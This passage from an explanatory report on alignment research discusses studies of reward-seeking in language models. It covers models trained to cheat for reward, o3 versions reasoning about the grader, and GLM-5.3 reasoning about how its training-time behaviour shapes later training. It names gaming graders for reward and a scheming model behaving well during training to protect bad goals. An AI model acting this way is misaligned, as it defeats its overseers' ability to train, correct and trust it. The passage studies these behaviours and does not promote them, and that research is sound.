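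To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to favour the user, one the grader and one the leadership. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, their shorter account of the work, reports that the measure identified the right party each time on short Python tasks. The researchers also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, that another group had trained to cheat for reward. It shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. A version of Kimi K2.5, another open model, had learned cheating less thoroughly and shifted far less.

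Reward-seeking spread even though it requires extra thinking. In tests designed to reveal it, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in about 30% of their written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues suggest that working out what the grader rewards is useful in many environments, so longer training gives a model more chances to discover this strategy. Mallen makes a similar argument for general motives.

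These results describe unfinished versions of one model, and they do not show that the released o3 behaved this way. The definition also covers a schemer that tries to score well only to protect some other goal. The experiments did not vary the optimiser, so reward-seeking may have grown more because of what training rewarded than because of any bias of gradient descent. Whatever the cause, reward-seeking may be hard to remove, because training does not correct a reward-seeker that accurately predicts what the grader will reward.

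### When a model reasons about its own training

In a 2026 clarification, Mallen wrote that the behavioral selection model leaves out reflection and deliberation, which might be the main source of AI motives. People change their goals by thinking and by talking to each other, and future AI systems with good memories might do the same after release. Nobody could predict those new goals directly from the biases of gradient descent.

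Some slight evidence already suggests that a model's reasoning could affect its training. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, October 2026) describes transcripts from routine tests of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model occasionally reasoned that if it misbehaved now, training might reinforce the behaviour. It also considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future situations. Nobody had asked it to think about this, and the test environments did not mention training or future models.

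Reasoning like this could matter because reinforcement learning strengthens only what a model does. If a model tries a certain cheat in 1% of 10,000 episodes, training has about 100 chances to reinforce it. If the model avoids the cheat to avoid becoming a model that cheats, training may have nothing to reinforce, however much reward the cheat would have earned. The model's early goals would then help determine its later ones, which is a stronger kind of path dependence than the maze agents showed.

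In the published examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that it was protecting the goals its developers intended. A model with bad goals could protect them the same way, by behaving well while it thought it was in training. Højmark and Newman saw this reasoning only occasionally, and in tests rather than in training, so it is unclear whether the reasoning has ever changed what a model learned. Their best guess is that it grew out of reward-seeking and elaborate reasoning about oversight during reinforcement learning. They want developers to search training transcripts for this reasoning and publish what they find.
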